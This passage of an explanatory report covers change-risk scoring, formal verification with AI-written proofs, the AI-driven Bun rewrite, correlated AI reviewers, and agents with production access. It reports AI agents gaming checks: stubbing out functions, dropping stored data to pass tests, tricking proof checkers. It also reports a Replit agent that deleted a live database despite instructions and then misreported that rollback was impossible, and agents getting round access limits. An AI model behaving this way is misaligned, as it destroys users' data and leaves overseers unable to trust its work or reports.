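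A flag can be useful even when it is nearly always wrong. In the example, 6% of flagged changes cause incidents, twelve times the average. If four approvers each spend ten minutes on every change, the company spends about 67,000 hours a year on approval. Moving half of that time to the flagged changes would give each one more than six and a half hours and leave 21 minutes for each of the others. If approvers found half of the faults in the flagged changes during these longer reviews, they would prevent 150 incidents a year.

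A pass changes the odds much less, raising the chance that a change will cause no incident from 99.5% to 99.8%. If the company treated each pass as a certificate of safety, 200 of its 95,000 certificates would be wrong, and it couldn't tell which. Lowering the threshold would reduce the number of wrong certificates, but even when Meta's best model held back half of all changes, it missed 35 of the 305 bad ones.

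The score is also the wrong kind of evidence for certification. A low score means that changes with similar features have seldom failed. A certificate for the payment limit should rest on evidence about that limit, such as a test of what happens at midnight, and a change can get a low score without that test.

### Letting low-scoring changes skip review

Meta now also uses its score to let some changes through without a human reviewer. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that people reviewed within a day fell. A change written by a person normally qualifies only if its score is among the safest 5%. For changes from automated sources, the limit is usually 20%, or 50% for sources with a good record. Each change must also pass other checks,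 most of which include an AI reviewer that reads the code.

By May 2026 the system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released over 331,000. Those it released caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. But this comparison favours automated review, because the system picks changes that were already unlikely to fail. In Meta's 2023 test, the safest half of changes caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half, before anyone treated the two halves differently. The new system also excludes sensitive code, which should widen the gap. A fairer test would randomly send some qualifying changes to human reviewers.

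An automated source must also have released a minimum number of changes over 60 days without an incident. By the 3/T bound, counting changes instead of hours, a source with 1,000 harmless changes could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, worse than the 0.17% average in Meta's 2023 data. The source would need nearly 1,800 changes without an incident to show that it was better than that average. Skipping review is still a reasonable risk for simple changes if it gives reviewers more time for difficult ones, and Meta can pause any source that causes problems.

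### Failures missing from the record

All these models learn from changes that have already failed. SENTRY's record covers five and a half years, and a kind of failure that happens at a bank once every ten years on average has a 58% chance of being absent from a record of that length. The record contains only 183 failures, spread over many kinds of fault, so a model can learn little about each kind. Abreu and colleagues also warn that past data may not represent future software, so a model may need regular retraining.

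SENTRY's similarity search works poorly for new kinds of change because it always returns the 100 most similar past requests, even if none of them is much like the new one. If those 100 were harmless, the search adds nothing to the new change's risk score. At CrowdStrike in July 2024, a search like this would probably have found the four earlier rules of the same type, all of which had worked. The bank could reduce the problem by also measuring how similar the closest past change is, and sending unfamiliar changes to specialists whatever their score.

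Latent defects also put wrong labels in the training data. Until November 2026, training data drawn from Microsoft's records would have labelled the July fix a success. The label becomes correct only if someone traces the outage to a change made months earlier, which may never happen for smaller incidents.

### Learning to satisfy the score

Replacing the questionnaire removes one way of gaming the process but leaves others. SENTRY's most influential input is whether a change is classed as standard, so a team could benefit from getting more of its work classed that way. The similarity search uses the requester's own text and gives more weight to shared words than to shared meaning. An engineer who noticed that "failover" raised the score could describe the same work without using the word.

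Meta shows developers why a change scored badly and what they could do to lower the score. Some of this advice should make changes safer. A change scores worse if it touches more files, and the FCA's data suggest that smaller releases go better. But a developer could split a 20-file change into ten two-file changes and release them all within an hour. Each would look safer than the original, although together they would do the same thing. The score also depends on the developer's experience, so a junior engineer could lower it by asking a senior colleague to submit the change.

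Keeping the model secret would make it harder to game, but approvers need to know why it flagged a change, and an explanation that helps them also helps a requester who wants a lower score. A bank can at least watch for gaming. If the share of low-scoring changes keeps rising and the number of incidents doesn't fall, people have probably learned to get low scores without making their changes safer.

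## Proofs of software, from the seL4 kernel to proofs written by AI

A risk score shows how often similar changes have failed, whereas a formal proof is evidence about the changed code itself and covers every input, including those no tester would think of. Unlike the model checking that Amazon's engineers used on their designs, a proof can also apply to the finished program. For decades proofs took so much work that few organisations used them. AI now writes many of them, so organisations can prove much more, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

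### A proof about the payment limit

The bank's payment limit might work like this, with money counted in pence so that £10,000 is 1,000,000:

```
new_total(total, amount):
    if total + amount <= 1000000:
        return total + amount     (send the payment)
    else:
        return total              (refuse it)
```

The specification has two parts. The *precondition* is what is assumed to be true before the code runs, which here is that the total is between 0 and 1,000,000 and the amount is not negative. The *postcondition* is what must be true after the code runs, which here is that the new total is also between 0 and 1,000,000.

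Software turns the code and the specification into *proof obligations*, the mathematical statements that must hold if the code is correct. There is one for each branch:

1. If total + amount is at most 1,000,000, then total + amount is between 0 and 1,000,000.
2. Otherwise, total is between 0 and 1,000,000.

The second follows directly from the precondition. The first holds in ordinary arithmetic, where adding two numbers that aren't negative can't give a negative result, but it can fail on many computers. A common type of whole number goes no higher than 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that gives −2,147,483,648. If a customer who has already sent a penny asks to send £21,474,836.47, the sum becomes negative, passes the check, and the bank sends the money.

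An engineer who tried to prove the first obligation would get stuck on this case. The fix is to check whether the amount is at most 1,000,000 − total, because that difference always stays between 0 and 1,000,000. The proof then covers all roughly two quadrillion combinations of total and amount.

Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, says in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* that people who rely on testing are never quite sure they have found every problem. A proof removes that doubt, but only for the property stated in the specification.

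### Specifications that a useless program can meet

The specification for the payment limit is too weak. A function that always returned the old total, and so refused every payment, would meet it too. The postcondition should also require the function to approve any payment that fits within the limit.

Sorting is the usual textbook example. Suppose the specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order. Also requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, since the program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 7, 7, 7. The specification also has to require that every item appear as many times in the output as in the input. Even then, the specification doesn't limit how long the program may take.

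Real projects have similar gaps. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original. This property is essential, but a program that never made files smaller would have it too. Lorica also describes an AI coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed its tests, and a proof of the same requirements would also have succeeded.

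Human programmers rarely exploit such gaps, because they know what a database is supposed to do. The gaps matter more when an AI agent is searching for any program that will pass.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with each other. CrowdStrike's error occurred in the kernel and crashed whole machines. seL4 is a very small kernel, and in July 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving that its code meets its specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof and the work needed to maintain it.

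The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly language, which gives the processor instructions directly. The proof had 200,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it.

The researchers described the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification sets out what each operation does, the executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. They proved that each lower level does only what the level above it allows. This let them prove many further properties using the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the code.

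Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, including 9 spent on reusable tools and methods. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a similar kernel correct would take about 6 person-years.

Testing and early use revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began proving it in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

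The proof doesn't cover the whole system. At first the researchers assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, worked correctly, but a later proof covered the machine code too. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts still assumed to be correct, including the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. The hardware assumption is a serious one because the proof's model of the hardware leaves out the guesses a processor makes about what to do next. Spectre, a family of processor flaws disclosed in 2018, lets one program infer another's secrets from the traces those guesses leave.

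The specification also had a gap. When the team later tried to prove that seL4 could stop information leaking between programs, they found many possible leaks, some of which surprised people who had worked on the kernel for years. The specification allowed these leaks, so they were not coding faults. The team fixed some by changing how the kernel shares processor time, and dealt with the others by setting conditions on how people configure the kernel.

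### What it costs to prove a change

Whenever someone commits a change to seL4, a computer reruns all the proofs and identifies the parts that no longer work. A proof fails when something it depends on changes, even if nobody suspected the connection. Boeing's engineers had no such help when they enlarged MCAS and had to judge which analyses to repeat. The method works only for properties that someone has specified, but it is a much better way to find out how much old evidence still holds after a change than most organisations have.

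Repairing the proofs can be expensive, though. Klein and colleagues give these examples:

| Change to seL4 | Work to make the change | Work to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Small local speed improvement | About a day | 2–3 days |
| New operation that combines existing ones | A day | Less than a week or so |
| Much faster way to pass messages | Not stated | 5 person-months |
| Permission to reply that works only once | Not stated | About 1 person-year |
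| Interrupts and a new memory system | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

Adding the single-use permission changed less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took 17% as much effort as the original proof. The kernel now had to create and delete permissions in the middle of other operations, which broke assumptions throughout the proof. The number of changed lines would have been a poor guide to how far the effects reached, which is a reason to be careful with risk scores that rely on the size of a change.

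The effort of proving changes affects which ones people make. The fastest unverified version of seL4 passed a message in 188 processor cycles, while the verified version took 227, because the team did not think every optimisation was worth proving. However, Klein and colleagues report that fixing bugs in the implementation, a common kind of change, is no longer needed once the proof is complete.

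### Faults in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each designed to run across several computers and each with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results.

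Faria (2017), writing to a mailing list on system safety, pointed out that all 16 bugs were in the specifications, the tools, or the "shim layer", unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking and found no bugs in the verified protocols, which coordinate the computers and are usually the hardest part to get right.

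*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's teaching notes on the paper, adds that a specification can guarantee too little or too much, for example about whether the system carries out a request at most once. Without that guarantee, a payment system might send the same payment twice.

The study is good evidence that proof works, since few unverified protocols would survive eight months of experts searching for bugs. It also suggests that testing after a proof is finished should concentrate on the operating system, the network and anything else the proof assumes is correct, because testing the verified part again will probably find little.

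### How far AI has cut the cost

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program met it. It tested nine models in three languages: Dafny, which was designed for verified programs; Verus, which adds proofs to programs written in Rust; and Lean, which is both a programming language and a general proof checker.

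| Language | How the model proves the code | Best single model | At least one of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Adds hints, and a solver does most of the proof | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | The same, but must also deal with details such as numbers that grow too large | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | Writes the steps of the proof | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The models usually had five attempts at each task, and most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Bursuc and colleagues also report that success at proving existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 68% is for one model in 2024, while the 96% combines the successes of several models in 2025. The best single model had reached 89%.

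Those models are now old, and researchers have since tried AI on the seL4 proof itself. The best earlier attempt, using GPT-4, proved 27% of a sample of its theorems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, proved 52% of 660 theorems with a model small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, also from 2026, reports up to 77.6%. The three used different sets of theorems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on other parts of the seL4 proof, an advantage it would not have on a new project, but it did about as well on three unrelated security projects.

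AI systems built specially for proving software correct may already be unnecessary. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) finds that general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, do better. In an earlier test, described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the work. By contrast, *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, from the developers of the verification language F*, reports that agents wrote all of a verified garbage collector, the part of a language that reclaims unused memory. The collector has more than 100,000 lines of code and proof and can replace the one in an existing version of the language OCaml. Agents have also built a similarly large verified version of TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts web traffic.

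In June 2026, a talk from Lean (2026) said that generating proof obligations inside proof assistants had "not scaled so far". In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, then proved that each tested program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes.

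The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. But the property proved here is much weaker than the one proved for seL4, because a library that always returned the wrong answer could still exit normally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover particular entry points on a modelled computer. That computer uses RISC-V, a processor design found in few laptops or phones, so a version compiled for another processor would need its own proof.

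In a stronger result, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Published standards are a good place to start because experts have already agreed on what the software should do.

By December 2026, AI routinely proves short functions correct when given a specification, and agents can produce proofs as long as those that once took a research team years. Proving that a whole product does what its users want is not yet routine, mainly because hardly anyone has written down precisely what the users want.

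There is less evidence about re-proving software after a change. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, includes a test of repairing proofs in an existing code repository. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs describes a proof that took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and guesses that agents could now do more than 95% of it. A better test would be to give agents seL4's old changes, such as the single-use permission, and measure how much of that person-year was still necessary.

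### Why nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof

No person will ever read all 180 million lines of proof, and nobody needs to, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A proof checker works through a proof one step at a time and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of logic. A proof that passes is therefore as good as one from a mathematician, even if the AI that wrote it was careless or deceptive.

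This relies on the checker being right and on the AI not getting round it. Bursuc and colleagues had to block several tricks, such as using a command that makes the checker accept a claim without proof, and rewriting the postcondition so that any program meets it. In August 2026, Lean's developers reported a bug in the core of its checker that could have let it accept a false statement. Running a second, separately written checker reduces this risk, although two checkers can share a mistake. Still, a few experts can study a checker far more thoroughly than anyone could study every proof it accepts.

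None of this helps with the specification. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard's version also allows zero, which makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake when they couldn't prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved.

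Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra. Buzzard said that the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard only that a computer had checked the proof could easily have been misled.

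A checker can't solve this, because it compares a proof with a formal statement, and what people want from software isn't a formal statement. Formalising those wishes would produce another specification, which someone would have to compare with what people meant. If an AI misunderstands the bank's rules and writes both the specification and the code, the two may agree and both be wrong, like CrowdStrike's validator and the tool it was checking.

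Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break rules nobody wrote down. These bugs rarely cause failures that automated tools can detect, and a proof can't rule one out until someone notices the missing rule. In *The proof is in the spec*, verification specialists Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. Their company sells help with that work, but the other evidence supports them. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

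People can at least test a specification before relying on it. They can check whether an absurd program would meet it, such as one that returns an empty list or refuses every payment, and AI can suggest thousands of such programs. They can also try to prove something that should follow from the specification, which is how the seL4 team found the leaks.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this approach to AI systems themselves. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI may soon be as critical to safety as the systems that already have to meet high safety standards, and that developers of sufficiently risky AI should have to demonstrate its safety. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a specification of the harm it must avoid, and a checkable proof that the AI will avoid that harm if the model is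 right. The proof may be that the probability of harm is below some limit, such as one in a million.

Suppose an AI manages the 100 gateways from the Microsoft example. Its world model describes how traffic spreads among them and gives each a capacity of 1,000 requests a second, which the specification forbids exceeding. The AI proposes taking 14 gateways out of service and proves that, even with a total of 66,000 requests a second, each of the other 86 would receive only about 767. The checker accepts the proof, but the gateways fail because the model leaves out a defect that makes them seize up above 750 requests a second.

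Many people doubt that anyone can model the world well enough, and past errors show why. Models have been wrong even about things that are much easier to model than people. Mitsubishi's model of the steam at San Onofre was wrong by a factor of two, and the proofs that Fonseca and colleagues studied rested on mistaken assumptions about ordinary operating systems.

Supporters can reply that a model may be cautious instead of exact, but engineers can be cautious only about quantities they have thought to include. If the AI had been required to assume that a gateway could fail above 700 requests a second, it would have had to keep 95 of them running, and the defect would have done no harm. A monitor could also hand control to a simpler system whenever conditions went outside the range the model covers. Both precautions are sensible, but they depend on engineers foreseeing what could go wrong.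 Mitsubishi's designers left no margin for tubes vibrating along the bars because they thought it couldn't happen.

Specifying harm raises a different problem, because people disagree about what counts as harm and would struggle to define it mathematically even if they agreed. But a specification needn't cover every harm. Engineers already write precise rules against particular disasters, such as overloading a power line, and a guarantee against a few of the worst would be valuable. Such rules would still permit any disaster that nobody listed. An AI that searches for the easiest plan that meets the rules may also find gaps in them, as the database agent did.

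Supporters of the plan don't need to prove how a modern AI model will behave in every situation, which seems out of reach because the model consists of billions of numbers that nobody designed individually. They can treat the model as untrusted and require a proof for each program or plan it produces, just as a proof can be checked without trusting its author. This demand for proof once looked like the weakest part of the plan, but the results of 2026 make it much more plausible for software than it was when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote.

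However, some useful actions will have no proof, because they are only probably safe or because the AI has to act before it can finish a proof. The operator must then refuse them or give up the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI with guarantees could remain competitive with AI without them. That seems realistic for a compression library or a power grid, where engineers have good models and largely agree on the limits, but much less so for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do after reading its answers.

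## The Bun rewrite: AI that writes and reviews changes

Few products have a specification exact enough for a proof, so organisations still rely on tests and reviews for most of the changes that AI writes. In May 2026, AI agents translated most of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser, into the programming language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published that July, reported that the agents had converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

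### Checking a million new lines

Bun's old language, Zig, leaves programmers to decide when to release memory the program no longer needs. Bun's programmers sometimes got this wrong, which caused crashes and made Bun use more and more memory. The compiler for the new language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

The rewrite added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them, which is more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original, but he relied mainly on other checks.

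He began by working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others reviewed it, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer caught a case where the new code gave a block of memory to another library to close later, then released the memory itself. The code compiled, but the library would have kept using the memory after its release.

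The process also needed correcting. When Sumner told the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that failed to compile with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

Bun's existing test suite was written in a different language from both the old version and the new one, so the same tests could run on both. On Linux it has about 60,000 tests, which make 1.4 million checks. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner accepted the rewrite into Bun's main code on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He says nobody skipped or deleted any of them.

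The AI reviewers compared the Rust files with the Zig originals, but a stricter method is to run both versions on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an account of a smaller rewrite, for the Ladybird web browser, that used this method. AI agents produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and the Rust code's output had to match the old version's byte for byte. Comparing outputs is harder for Bun, because its behaviour often depends on timing and on other computers. The old version's behaviour is also sometimes wrong, since Sumner counts 128 bugs in it that the new version fixes.

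The speed of the rewrite made it easier to compare the new program with the old one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites by hand tend to overrun because people keep adding features to the old program, which the new one then has to match. The Bun rewrite took 11 days, so the old program had little time to change.

Users then received the new version in stages. Bun first offered it to volunteers as a canary release, and from 17 June Anthropic included it in Claude Code, its programming agent. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. Prisma, a database company, had trouble with growing memory use in the old version, so it tested the new one against those failures before putting it into production. Bun's engineers also began fuzzing its parsers continuously. By July, 100 billion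 runs had led to about 15 fixes.

### The 19 regressions

By the time of his report, Sumner knew of 19 things that the rewrite had broken, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true and stops the program if it isn't. In the old Zig code, the assertion also added a file to a list that Bun needed for updating web pages during development, and this step always ran. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the finished product to save time, so the compiler removed that step too. The feature worked in debugging builds but failed in the ones that users receive.

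In another case, an agent used a placeholder number, with a comment that someone should replace it later, and nobody did. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Other regressions were a crash on certain text with an odd number of bytes and a stray "r" after package names.

Nineteen mistakes is a small number for a million lines, about one for every 53,000. But it includes only what people had found in less than two months, mostly before the first stable release. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) announced 202 fixes in September, but that total includes requests for new features as well as faults, so we can't tell from it how many more mistakes the rewrite had introduced.

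### What the old tests could vouch for

Andrew Kelley makes the most direct objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He created Zig, so he has as much reason to defend it as Sumner has to praise Claude. He asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch the faults in a million lines of unreviewed code when it had failed to catch so many in the old code. He thinks projects get rid of bugs by putting in engineering time, and that a new language is no substitute. He also argues that Bun could have made most of its gains in speed and size without leaving Zig.

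Kelley is right that the tests can't show the new code to be free of faults. Sumner only needed them to show that the new version behaves like the old one, and 1.4 million checks are good evidence of that for the behaviour they cover. He could also rely on Rust's compiler to catch memory faults, except in the roughly 4% of the code where programmers have switched off some of its protections. Neither check covers faults unrelated to memory in untested behaviour, such as the missing step in the assertion. Calling the code "unreviewed" is fair only if review by AI doesn't count.

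Sumner puts the cost of the rewrite at about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. A commenter in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a forum thread about Kelley's post, objects that this leaves out the remaining work, because the result is Zig code in Rust's syntax. Sumner plans to tidy the code gradually, but each tidying is another change, and a line-by-line comparison becomes less useful as the code moves further from the original.

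A rewrite is also unusually easy to check. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) points out that the existing program serves as the specification, although agents tend to miss the old system's hidden behaviour. A new feature, such as the bank's payment limit, has no older version to compare it with.

### GitHub's gradual rewrite

GitHub, which hosts software projects, was more cautious in rewriting the program that runs its Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the rewrite, which came to more than 800,000 lines. Agents wrote most of it in about 14.5 weeks. The work cost around $120,000 and took three weeks of Stephen Toub's own time.

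Sumner had replaced everything at once because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old parts to the new. GitHub accepted that extra work and converted one component at a time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the conversion. If a release went wrong, the engineers had only a few recently converted components to check, and could restore the old version of one while keeping the other conversions.

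Although the migration was done in smaller steps, its pull requests still averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) stresses that no human read all of it.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

More than 12,000 organisations now have Copilot review every pull request automatically, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. This figure shows how popular AI review is but doesn't measure how many faults it misses.

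*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned problems that human reviewers had raised in real projects into tests, then checked whether an AI reviewer's comments led to code that passed them. Four review tools together succeeded on only about 40% of the tasks. This is partly because AI reviewers often comment on different things from people, and some of those comments may have been just as valuable. Newer models probably do better. Still, a company that replaced its human reviewers with these tools would have lost many of the comments those reviewers made.

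Companies that use AI reviewers in production mostly report how people respond to the comments. Uber said in 2025 that engineers rated 75% of its system's comments as useful and acted on more than 65%. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan et al., 2025) found that developers at the appliance maker Beko resolved 74% of the AI's comments, but that the average time to close a pull request rose from just under six hours to over eight. Anthropic said in March 2026 that its engineers had marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect.

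These figures measure different things. A developer may act on a comment about a misleading name, which is not a fault, or ignore a false alarm without marking it as one. Anthropic also sells its reviewer. None of the three companies says how many faults the AI missed, which a manager would need to know before letting it approve changes alone.

Human reviewers still reject much of what agents write. Microsoft's .NET team, which maintains widely used programming tools, tracked 878 pull requests from an AI agent. It counted 67.9% as successful, compared with 87.1% of those from Microsoft's own staff. The comparison is rough, because people chose which tasks to give the agent and may have included some they would not have attempted themselves.

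### Tests written by AI

AI can write tests much faster than people can, but each test needs the right expected result. Suppose the bank's code mistakenly refuses a payment of exactly £10,000. An AI that writes tests to match the code may add one that passes only if the payment is refused. That test will then pass with the faulty code and fail when anyone corrects it.

Meta has tried two ways round this. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), Foster and colleagues had an AI add faults to working code, then write tests that passed on the original and failed on the faulty copy. They applied the method to 10,795 pieces of Android code and produced 571 tests intended to protect users' privacy. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Such tests are good at catching future changes that break something, but they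 can't find existing faults because the method treats the current code as correct.

The other way is to write tests that should fail if a proposed change contains a fault. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports an analysis of 22,126 generated tests. The researchers used rules and AI models to discard likely false alarms, then took 41 suspicious results to engineers. Eight were real faults, four of which would have caused serious failures. The other 33, about four in five, were false alarms that had survived the filtering. Preventing four serious failures is probably worth 33 wasted conversations, but not if engineers get so used to false alarms that they stop reading the warnings.

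### When reviewers miss the same faults

Sumner used two AI reviewers for every change. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If they miss them independently, both miss only 1%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, and each misses a share p, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss a defect is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second reviewer catches 45% of the defects the first one missed, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

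Adding reviewers may not help much either. Suppose that this type of reviewer never notices 53 out of 1,000 faults, and that each reviewer independently misses 5% of the other 947, or about 47. Each reviewer misses about 100 faults in total. Two together miss about 55, which matches the correlation of 0.5, and ten would still miss the 53 that none of them can notice.

In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found the same problem in people, whose separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran the versions on a million inputs. More than one version failed on 1,255 of them, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions had failed independently.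 Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

Critics disputed the experiment at the time, partly because students wrote the programs and partly because the method for keeping the versions separate was simpler than some engineers recommended. These objections are reasons to doubt the exact figure, but they don't justify assuming that the versions fail independently. Engineers would have to demonstrate that before multiplying failure rates together.

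Language models seem to have the problem too. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that models used as judges favour answers from models like themselves.

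Both studies mainly used questions with fixed answers. Reviewing code is a different task, and a reviewer that can run the program may catch a mistake it would have made itself. So the 60% can't be put into the formula above. But the finding about better models is worrying, because a company that buys its second reviewer from a competitor may get less independence than it expects, and that independence may shrink each year as models improve.

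At Bun, the same model, Claude, wrote and reviewed the code. Hiding the writer's reasoning from the reviewers kept them from accepting a bad argument because it sounded convincing, but they still shared any gaps in the model's knowledge of Rust. At least some of the 19 regressions got past the writer, the reviewers and the tests. The most useful checks were probably those that worked differently from Claude, such as the compiler and the old test suite, and a proof checker has the same advantage.

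An organisation can measure the correlation between two reviewers' misses by planting faults. If it plants 200 and each reviewer misses 20, independence predicts that about two will escape both. If 11 do, the correlation is about 0.5. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, but the people who choose them may leave out the kind that nobody thinks of. A rough measurement would still be better than assuming that two approvals are twice as good as one.

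### AI agents with access to production

Review can help only if it happens before a change takes effect. An agent with access to production can act first.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically. That is a better fix than a firmer instruction, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it.

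The second case is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. According to its sources, engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes, and the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. By its account, the interruption was limited to one region and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless someone configures it otherwise.

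The agent's involvement may not have been a coincidence, even though Amazon has a good point about permissions. A person with the same excessive access might have used it for years without deleting a live environment to fix a problem. Access rules written for people rely on that restraint. Amazon seems to have partly accepted this, since it then required a second person to review access to production.

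In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected many more cases. They began with 16,586 reports that users had filed about 13 AI models and coding tools. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and people then read those and confirmed 547 safety failures. The study looked only for failures that happened while agents were doing ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

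| What happened | Number of the 547 failures |
|---|---|
| The agent destroyed data, code or system files | 134 |
| It got round an access restriction | 100 |
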